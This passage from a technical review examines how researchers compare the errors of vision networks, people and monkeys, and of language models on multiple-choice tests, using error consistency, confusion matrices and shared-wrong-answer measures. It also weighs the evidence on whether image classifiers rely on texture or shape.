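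When Qian and colleagues replaced the conversion with a small classifier trained on each network's internal activations, the values became similar to those from another set of pictures, which two monkeys had viewed while researchers recorded from their visual cortex. Qian and colleagues decoded the monkeys' "decisions" from those recordings. On that set, κ averaged 0.23 between networks and 0.13 between networks and monkeys, and was 0.22 between the two monkeys. Networks still resembled monkeys less than the monkeys resembled each other, but the contrast was much weaker than in the 2020 results.

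### Copied answers and confidence intervals

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine that system B copies system A's result on a share c of the pictures, so that it is right where A is right and wrong where A is wrong. On the rest it errs independently, with the same accuracy as A. The two agree on every copied picture and on the usual chance share of the others:

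observed = c + (1 − c) × expected.

Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = c. In the example with 160 pictures, B would copy 80 results and agree by chance on 62.5% of the other 80, or 50, for a total of 130 agreements. Neither system has to copy the other, but a κ of 0.5 means they agree as often as if one had copied half its results from the other and matched the rest only by chance.

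This reading requires equal accuracies. Otherwise, κ is c multiplied by a mismatch factor,

f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected),

where p₁ is the accuracy of the system that supplies the copied results. The factor depends on who copies whom. For the systems with accuracies of 95% and 55%, the maximum κ of 0.12 could mean that the weaker one copies 58% of the stronger one's results, or that the stronger one copies 11% of the weaker one's. Klein and colleagues point out that f equals 1 whenever p₁ is one half. They therefore recommend choosing pictures on which people are right about half the time when comparing people with networks of differing accuracy.

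Bootstrapping measures how much κ depends on the particular pictures in the test. It draws a new set of the same size at random from the original pictures, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. That is roughly the difference between people and machines in Model-VS-Human, a 2021 benchmark that compares 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered picture.

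Klein and colleagues applied the method to that benchmark. The main finding survived, since people agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. The order of the networks was less secure. No network's interval was clear of its neighbours' intervals, although the ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of the pairs of networks kept their order. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, the best network stood out on error consistency, but any of the rest of the top ten could have been second. (Klein and colleagues had to simulate the individual answers for Brain-Score, because nobody had stored them.)

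These intervals account only for chance variation in which pictures were tested, not for the effect of unequal accuracy, which was large in many of the benchmark's conditions. For new experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and accuracies near 75%, and always below 90%.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

More recent models are accurate enough to avoid the largest mismatches with people. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions for *LAION-C*, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small tiles or covering it with geometric shapes. These distortions were unlikely to occur even in training sets gathered from the whole web. Nineteen people classified distorted pictures in 11,400 trials. The best model averaged 67.5% correct over the whole benchmark, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person.

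The models' κ with people nevertheless ranged only from about 0 to 0.4, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to another passage in the same paper. Li and colleagues concluded that models had overtaken people by using different strategies, and they suspect that the models used the background. In one distortion, small patches of other photographs cover nearly all of the picture, and some models still name the object from the bits of background that remain. This explanation is plausible, but the κ values are hard to judge because only one person saw each picture, so there is no κ between people to compare them with.

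*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) does include such a comparison. It tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study, using the answers of the same ten people. The average κ between two people was 0.489. People averaged 71.9% accuracy, and 34 of the 45 models did better.

| System | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
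| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Only the first four models in the table reached the human figure. The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy had a median of 78% of that figure. Newer versions were not reliably closer to people, and the two Claude Opus models are an example.

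The difference between the four models and the rest is small. Several models outside the group were within 0.02 of the human figure, and, other things being equal, an interval for 80 pictures is more than twice as wide as one for 400. A model that is more accurate than people must also be right on some pictures that people get wrong, which lowers its maximum κ. But accuracy does not fully explain the differences in κ, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both right on 81.2% of the silhouettes but had κ values of 0.460 and 0.329, respectively.

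Across these studies, the best current models score well above the near-zero values of 2020. On silhouettes, some now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Nobody has shown the same for more complex pictures.

### The same strategy can produce different errors

Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They infer that two systems with a κ of zero are not using the same strategy. This inference fails when errors are partly random.

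Two runs of the same strategy can have an expected κ of 0. This would happen if a system worked out the right category for every picture but pressed a wrong button on a random quarter of them. Run twice on the same pictures, it would be 75% accurate each time, but its errors would fall on a new random set of pictures in each run, so they would overlap only as much as expected by chance.

Now suppose that the system never slips on the easier half of the pictures and slips half the time on the harder half. It is still 75% accurate. Two runs agree on all the easy pictures and on half of the hard ones, which makes 75%, so κ = (0.75 − 0.625)/0.375, or one third. If instead the system always failed on the same quarter of the pictures, κ would be 1. In general, let q be the probability that the system gets a given picture right, and p its average accuracy. The expected κ between two runs is

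Var(q) / (p(1 − p)),

where Var(q) is the variance of q from picture to picture. The value is high when success depends on the picture and low when it depends on luck.

An investigator needs to know how well each system agrees with itself. For people, this means showing the same pictures again after enough time has passed for them to forget their answers. A network with fixed weights usually gives the same answers every time, for a κ of 1, so it is more informative to train the network again. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training pictures, or tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware. The copies had a κ of only about 0.7 with the original. A network of a different design had about the same κ, so by this measure it was as close to the original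 as a retrained copy was. Comparing its κ with 1 instead would have suggested a substantial difference between the designs.

Repeated measurements also allow a correction for noise. Qian and colleagues apply one to a related measure, which correlates how strongly two systems lean towards one category or another on each picture. They split each system's neurons or units into two halves, calculate the leanings from each half, and divide the correlation between systems by the geometric mean of the correlations between each system's own halves. For equally accurate systems, κ is itself a correlation between right-or-wrong scores, so the same correction applies. If a person's κ with their own repeated answers is 0.36 and a network's is 1, the expected κ between them cannot exceed √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6, and an observed κ of 0.3 would be half that maximum.

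This example also shows that a network can have a higher κ with a person than a second person does, because two people both make random slips, whereas a network may make none. Athreya and Malladi's human figure of 0.489, which they call a ceiling, is better understood as the agreement between a typical pair of people. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. When they compared each person with the average of the other nine, the values ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so even the highest-scoring model was within the range of individual people.

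Noise alone does not seem to explain the difference between networks and primates. After correcting for noise, Qian and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.29 between monkeys and 43 ImageNet networks, compared with 0.57 between the two monkeys. More accurate networks resembled the monkeys less. The human-like standard is uncertain because it rests on only two monkeys, but a test on a monkey from another experiment showed the same trend.

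### Different strategies can produce the same errors

In the example of easy and hard pictures, two unrelated strategies can give the same κ as two runs of one strategy. If both always succeed on the easy half, and each succeeds on its own random half of the hard pictures, the κ between them is again one third. For almost any method, a large, clear photograph of a dog is easy and a cluttered one with the dog in a corner is hard. Athreya and Malladi show algebraically that κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's success on each picture and the share of people who get that picture right. It therefore measures whether the model tends to fail on the same pictures as people, whatever the reason.

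Meding and colleagues found that much of the agreement between networks on ImageNet comes from pictures that are easy or hard for nearly all of them. They compared eleven networks chosen to differ as much as possible in design and training. On 46.0% of the test pictures, all the networks or all but one were right, and on 11.5%, all or all but one were wrong. When they removed these "trivial" and "impossible" pictures, κ dropped sharply, in many cases almost to zero. The networks chose among ImageNet's own categories, so the conversion to broad categories that Qian and colleagues criticised cannot explain the original agreement.

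The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the selection itself pushes κ down, although, as Meding and colleagues note, two networks could still agree on the remaining pictures. With only two equally accurate networks, removing every picture that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements and force κ to −1. With eleven networks, the effect is weaker. A fairer test would use one group of networks to decide which pictures to remove and another to calculate κ.

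People can often tell which pictures are difficult for a network. Nine observers saw pairs of one trivial and one impossible picture, and correctly chose the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. In a second experiment, impossible pictures more often contained several kinds of object, lacked a clear main subject or showed an object in an odd way. A person and a network may agree on such pictures because of the photographs themselves, even if they process them differently.

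Wrong labels have the same effect. If the answer key calls a spoon a ladle, every system that recognises the spoon is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and two systems always fail on those pictures. On the rest, each is 95% accurate and they err independently. Their κ would be about 0.49, all of it due to the wrong labels. If they were 70% accurate on the correctly labelled pictures, κ would be only about 0.10, because their own errors would outnumber the label errors. This fits Meding and colleagues' finding that bad labels played only a minor part, since their ResNet-18 variants were right about 69% of the time. For today's more accurate models, the same number of bad labels could matter much more.

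Silhouettes avoid only some of these problems. Filling in an outline removes all the detail inside it, and some silhouettes don't show enough to identify the object. People and models may both fail on those pictures because the information is missing. Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each system gave, so if a person calls a bear's silhouette a dog and a model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

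## Which wrong answer is given: confusions among objects and among answer options

A confusion matrix counts how often each true class receives each answer, so unlike error consistency (κ), it records which wrong answers were given. Its diagonal counts the correct answers, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake.

Suppose two classifiers each sort 100 pictures of zebras, 100 of horses and 100 of tigers. Both name every horse and tiger correctly, and both fail on the same 30 zebras, but they give different wrong answers for those zebras. Each has an accuracy of 90% and their κ is 1, so they are identical by the measures of the previous section.

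| | "Zebra" | "Horse" | "Tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Classifier B | 70 | 3 | 27 |

When A misidentifies a zebra, it usually mistakes it for a horse, which has the same outline, while B usually mistakes it for a tiger, which also has stripes. This suggests that A relies on outline and B on surface pattern, though B might instead tend to answer "tiger" when it is unsure.

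### Estimating similarity from confusions

This use of confusions comes from research on speech. In a 1955 study by George Miller and Patricia Nicely, listeners heard syllables through noise and reported the consonant. They often confused "p", "t" and "k" with one another but seldom took any of them for "b", "d" or "g". It therefore took less noise to hide where in the mouth a consonant is formed than to hide whether the vocal cords vibrate.

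The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce later worked out how to separate similarity from a habit of giving certain answers. In their model, the probability of answering j when the true class is i is

Pᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼbⱼ / Σₖ sᵢₖbₖ,

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two classes, bⱼ is the bias towards answer j, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. A class has a similarity of 1 with itself, and similarity is the same in both directions. Multiplying the ratio of wrong to right answers in one direction by the ratio in the other makes the biases cancel:

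sᵢⱼ = √[(Pᵢⱼ/Pᵢᵢ) × (Pⱼᵢ/Pⱼⱼ)].

Someone sorting zebras and horses in fog might call half the zebras horses, but only 1 in 17 horses a zebra. The ratios of wrong to right answers are 1 and 1/16, so the similarity is √(1 × 1/16), or 0.25. Someone who found the animals just as similar but had no preference for either answer would mislabel one in five of each animal. Shepard treated similarity as falling exponentially with distance, so a researcher can turn a table of similarities into a map on which easily confused classes lie close together.

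The method needs errors in both directions. Classifiers A and B never took a horse or a tiger for a zebra, so the formula gives a similarity of zero for every pair and doesn't show how the two classifiers differ. Accurate systems leave many cells empty, which is one reason experimenters make their tasks hard.

### People, monkeys and networks

In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) collected enough errors by showing each picture for a tenth of a second. The viewer then chose which of two objects, such as a zebra or a dog, had appeared. The 24 objects made 276 pairs. They rendered each object at a random angle, size and position and pasted it onto an unrelated background, so the background offered no clue to the object. They tested 1,472 people online and five macaques, which worked on touchscreens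 in their home cages for drops of juice. They also tested several networks trained on ImageNet, after retraining the last layer to recognise the 24 objects.

For each pair, the researchers measured how well each system told the two objects apart, using an index that separates this ability from a preference for one answer. They then correlated these scores with the pooled human subjects' scores and corrected for noise, so that a perfect replica of the human pool would be expected to score 1. They repeated this for 240 individual pictures, after subtracting each object's average, and again for each picture paired with each wrong option.

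| Agreement with the human pool | Pairs of objects | Single pictures | Pictures paired with wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Monkeys | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Inception-v3 (a network) | above 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The networks' confusions between objects resembled people's. People, monkeys and networks all tended to confuse camels with dogs, for example, whereas a simple comparison of pixels agreed with people at only 0.41. On individual pictures, the networks fell well short of both people and monkeys, though Inception-v3 came closest. Averaging over pictures had hidden this difference, because two systems can both confuse camels with dogs a fifth of the time even if one fails on camels seen from the front and the other on camels against a cluttered background.

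The networks also differed from people in similar ways. Retrained copies of Inception-v3 shared 79% of the explainable variation in these differences, and networks of other designs shared 70% with Inception-v3. Changing the training pictures while keeping the design lowered the shared variation to 57%, so in this comparison the training data affected the pattern of errors more than the design did. The size, position, pose and contrast of the object did not explain the networks' failure to match people.

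These networks are now outdated, since the newest dates from the mid-2010s. The comparison with other primates has held up better. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* found a picture-by-picture correlation with people of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues tested monkeys on rules for sorting pictures. According to a commentary, *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, the monkeys could apply a rule such as indoor versus outdoor to new pictures, but not one that separated Eastern from Western cultural objects, which people manage well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved more like networks trained to match images with language. The monkeys could learn other rules, so they probably failed on the cultural one because they lack knowledge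 that people get from elsewhere.

### Comparing whole patterns of confusion

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) used a single distance to measure how much two confusion matrices differ. They compared a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, with several Vision Transformers (ViTs) on cue-conflict pictures in 16 categories. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, while a transformer learns which parts of the picture to combine.

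They first turned each system's errors into shares that add up to 1. The class-wise version asks what share of the errors falls on each of the 16 true classes. The inter-class version asks what share falls in each of the 240 cells off the diagonal, so it also registers the wrong answer. For two sets of shares p and q with average m, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

JS(p, q) = √{[D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / 2}, where D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ).

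With logarithms to base 2, the distance ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. The two zebra classifiers have a class-wise distance of 0, because both make errors only on zebras, and an inter-class distance of 0.73.

In the experiment, the class-wise distance from people correlated closely with κ, and on both measures the transformers were closer to people than the ResNet was. The inter-class distance did not correlate with κ, and on that measure the ResNet was closer to people. Tuli and colleagues then trained one network of each type further on rotated, blurred and recoloured photographs. The ResNet became less like people on κ and on the inter-class distance, while the transformer did not change significantly.

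The reversal may be real, but a distance over 240 cells is sensitive to the number of errors. If errors fell evenly over the cells, two samples of 1,000 errors from the same system would be about 0.3 apart on the inter-class measure, compared with 0.07 on the class-wise one. The distance grows when there are fewer errors. A network that makes fewer mistakes can therefore look less human just because of sampling noise, so the comparison needs equal numbers of errors or a correction for that noise.

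### Language models that choose the same wrong option

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice. Option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next, so there are no fixed classes from which to build a confusion matrix. Researchers instead count how often two models choose the same wrong option on the same question.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for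 random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the Helm questions (about 22%), and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. So many matching wrong answers, unlike matching right ones, are very hard to explain unless the models have a common origin.

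Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted κ instead, in a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It keeps κ's formula but redefines the observed and expected agreement. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option, right or wrong, if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns. If the models put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the correct option, and every question has n options, the expected agreement is

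p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1).

The second part assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. They are both right on 45 questions and both wrong on 25. Their κ is 0.375 no matter which wrong options they choose. Their CAPA is 0.32 if they choose the same wrong option on 15 of the 25, and 0.06 if they never choose the same one.

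Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. CAPA could exaggerate this trend, because a weak model that spreads its probability evenly over the options has a CAPA of 0 even with an exact copy of itself. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since other similarity measures showed a consistent trend and Kim and colleagues found one using only the models' chosen answers.

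### Why wrong answers coincide

A mundane explanation is a wrong answer key, which, like the mislabelled pictures, matters more as models improve. When the key is wrong, models that know the right answer all choose the same option and are marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions and two models otherwise err independently. If each knows the right answer 60% of the time, they will agree on about 37% of the questions that both are marked wrong on, close to the third expected by chance. If each knows it 90% of the time, they will agree on about 78%. Wrong keys alone could therefore make agreement rise with accuracy, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues separate out this effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of shared errors, but all four models it tested were wrong on only six of 46 graduate-level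 science questions, too few to tell the causes apart.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, options that nearly fitted drew more errors than options chosen at random, and the gap was wider in more capable models. In Amharic, where the models were close to guessing, errors were spread almost evenly across the wrong options. This offers another reason why better models share more errors, since a model must understand a question before a nearly right answer can mislead it. On a Colombian law test, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes partly to attractive options. That figure may overstate the agreement, because when only one or two models miss a question, the most popular wrong option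 necessarily accounts for at least half the errors.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) compared wrong options within the same question. Each question had one wrong option written by a human expert and two written by a Qwen model. The human-written option drew 22% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. This share was nearly the same for other Qwen models (21.0%) as for models from other families (22.9%), so belonging to the same family as the model that wrote the options made little difference. Either the machine-written options were more misleading overall, or language models in general favor machine-written text. Testing people on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

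Models can share errors for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. The smallest model in *ADAGE*, Gemma 3 270M, chose option D 89.6% of the time, much like a rat with a position habit. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when the options were reordered. This pattern depended on a single small model, so it cannot explain the agreement among strong models.

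Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted the chance baseline to account for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. If nearly every model that misses a question picks option C, a pair's agreement on C counts for little. They then compared the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts by testing how much better a compression program could shorten two replies together than separately. Pairs whose replies had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22.

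This result suggests that some pairs of models share errors for reasons beyond the question itself. But the baseline removes too much for finding a common strategy. If all 38 models reached option C by the same faulty reasoning, the baseline would treat their agreement as chance.

The effect of shared training material is easiest to see between closely related models. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model built on the Mamba architecture with a Falcon transformer and with transformers from two other developers. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, CAPA was 0.06 between the two Falcon models and below 0.02 between the Mamba model and each of the other developers' transformers. After tuning, the Falcon transformer had a higher CAPA with the other developers' transformers (0.16 to 0.17) than with the Falcon Mamba model (0.11). Goel and colleagues suggest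 that training data and tuning may matter more than architecture. This fits the vision results, but the evidence is weak because the comparison included only one Mamba design and did not deliberately vary the training data.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models to judge single claims true or false, so there were no competing options. They also trained probes to predict from the models' activations whether each claim was true. On false claims, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25 for their written answers and 0.28 for the probes. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the probes made fewer shared errors only because they were more accurate. A common habit in how models phrase their answers therefore cannot fully explain the shared errors. The overlap may come from what the models have learned, although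 probes trained on the same claims could also pick up the same accidental regularities.

The evidence for tempting options and for common origins is good, at least in some cases. The evidence for a common strategy is much weaker, because almost any procedure will sometimes lead to a tempting option. A question is better at revealing a common strategy if each wrong option follows from a different mistake. For example, a model that calculates 2 + 3 × 4 from left to right will answer 20, and one that adds all the numbers will answer 9. If two models choose 20, and keep choosing the left-to-right answer when the numbers change, a shared procedure is a much better explanation than a shared tendency to choose 20.

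## Do image classifiers go by texture or by shape?

When shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a classifier that answers "cat" has gone by shape, and one that answers "elephant" has gone by texture. A 2018 test using such pictures became the best-known evidence that image networks and people use different strategies. Later researchers have questioned nearly every step of that inference, and some have reached the opposite conclusion.

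### Cue-conflict images

One convolutional network was given only squares of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, yet the right category was among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet test photographs. This suggested that such networks might not need to recognise objects the way many researchers had assumed they did, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

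Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but this did not show that they had been relying on texture, because networks often fail on kinds of pictures that were not in their training data. The researchers needed pictures that looked more like photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

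They made these cue-conflict images by style transfer, which adjusts a picture's pixels until an image network's activations match two targets. The first target is the layout of the activations for a photograph of, for example, a cat. The second is how strongly pairs of the network's features occur together in a picture of elephant skin, averaged over the whole picture. These averages record which patterns are present but not where. The resulting image keeps the cat's contours but has elephant skin all over it, including the background.

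The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, which the error-consistency study of 2020 later reused. For objects without a distinctive surface, the "texture" was a crowd of them, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had correctly identified every photograph and every texture on its own. In 80 of the pictures both cues came from the same category, which left 1,200 with a conflict. The score is

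shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gives the shape's label for 120 pictures, the texture's label for 480 and some other label for 600 has a shape bias of 120/(120 + 480), or 20%.

Ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers gave the people neutral instructions, telling them that there was no right or wrong answer. They told another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

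Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The resulting network had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to go by shape, and the researchers concluded that the preference for texture came from the training pictures. They suggested that texture may be a shortcut that is sufficient for ImageNet and easier to learn than shape.

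### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this experiment:

- The textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. A texture made from chairs, for example, contains recognisable parts of chairs.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from every position, so the texture has an advantage in area.
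- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their alternative is a suppression test on 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid (tiles about 37 pixels wide) also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any given photograph and chose from written category names instead of icons.

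The table shows the accuracy each system kept, as a percentage of its accuracy on the original photographs.

| System | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
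| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when the fine shuffle disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. A newer training recipe for the same architecture removed much of this weakness. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people.

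The 28% figure is partly a result of the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half, whereas people just had to choose a category. When the researchers accepted the network's top choice instead, its score rose to 36%, and its score without texture rose to 84%. Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the tiles meet. In a control with an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 54% when the researchers added only those lines to the intact photograph and 7% when they shuffled the tiles. The lines alone lower the score a lot, but they don't account for the whole effect.

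The pattern also held beyond the 800 photographs, which the researchers had chosen mainly because a ResNet50 was confident about them. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Understandable exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and guacamole, for which it depended unusually little on local shape. The training images also made a difference. Of three kinds of network, those trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost the most accuracy from smoothing, and those trained on medical images generally depended more on colour.

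### Preference and reliance

These results are compatible with the 2018 experiment because the two tests measure different things. A cue-conflict test measures preference, or which cue a classifier follows when the two disagree, while a suppression test measures reliance, or how much its performance on ordinary pictures depends on a cue.

A network can rely mostly on shape in ordinary photographs and still have a shape bias of 0% when shape and texture conflict. Suppose a network gives two points to the category that the shape suggests and three to the category that the texture suggests, then picks the category with the highest total. In a set of ten ordinary photographs, shape is informative in all ten, but texture is informative in only three, because the other seven show things like cars and boats with plain surfaces. The network gets all ten right without texture but only three right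 without shape, so it relies far more on shape. If an experimenter then covers each shape with a vivid texture from another category, the network picks the texture's category every time, by three points to two, which gives a shape bias of 0%. Similarly, the well-trained rats in the cross-maze made their habitual turn even though they still knew where the food was.

Reliance on a cue is hard to measure because accuracy can fall either when a network depends heavily on the cue or when the alteration destroys more of the picture. Shuffling 36 tiles and smoothing a surface may not be equally severe. Burgert and colleagues did check that each alteration affected the intended cue, and shuffling scored 1.000 for preserving texture. But their texture measures cover only fine detail and are capped at 1, so they would not register the break-up of a pattern larger than a tile or the extra detail that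 the tile edges add.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the alterations on a common scale. They describe every picture by a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories of unaltered pictures. They then calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, before and after an alteration. The damage is

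1 − J(altered) / J(original).

If the ratio falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. They blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

Jiang and colleagues replaced both alterations as well as equalising the damage, so the new alterations may have reversed the result. In a preliminary comparison that did not match the damage, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%), as did three of the other four networks. Blur also isolates texture poorly, because it softens edges. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on painted pictures had a strong shape bias, yet it was more vulnerable to blur than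 the ordinary one, and they suggested that it relied on sharp edges. A large loss under blur could therefore mean reliance on texture, on sharp edges, or on both.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the original cue-conflict images and found that shape and texture were neither cleanly separated nor equally visible. If style transfer isolated shape, the categories whose shapes networks recognise best in these images should also be the ones they recognise best as silhouettes and line drawings. The correlation held mainly for line drawings, so the images test local contours more than overall outline. Accuracy at naming the texture also correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

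Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each picture. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. In some pictures one of the two is almost invisible, such as the shape of a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

Shape bias doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that correctly names the shape on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that manages 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise simply because it gets worse at using texture. One ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny malicious changes to a picture, had a shape bias of 74%. But on a separate test of recognising shapes alone, it scored 0.43, below the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.56.

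Another objection is that the cue-conflict test ignores answers outside its 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits are not on the list, the test records "cat". With all 1,000 answers allowed, convolutional networks named the shape on an average of 4% of pictures and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Kim and colleagues are right that this distorts the results, but it mostly makes networks look more shape-biased. Those averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all answers allowed and 40% with the restricted list, so the restriction cannot explain why networks looked texture-biased. For ResNet-50, shape bias rose only from 19% to 22%.

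Kim and colleagues' replacement test presents each cue separately. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside an object. A network scores 1 if its first choice is right, 1/2 if its second is, 1/3 if its third is, and so on. ResNet-50 averaged 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. Its texture preference is therefore about 0.5, compared with 0.78 on cue-conflict images. The test can detect a network that goes by texture, since the network restricted to 9-pixel squares scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

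However, this test no longer measures which cue dominates, because no picture contains conflicting cues. A network could recognize objects equally well from either cue alone and still follow texture whenever the two disagree. The balance also depends on the choice of categories, since the shape score comes from objects picked for their distinctive forms, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture score from others picked for their surfaces, such as strawberries and brain coral. The even result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues when they are clear, but not that it uses them equally on ordinary photographs.

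### Visual anagrams

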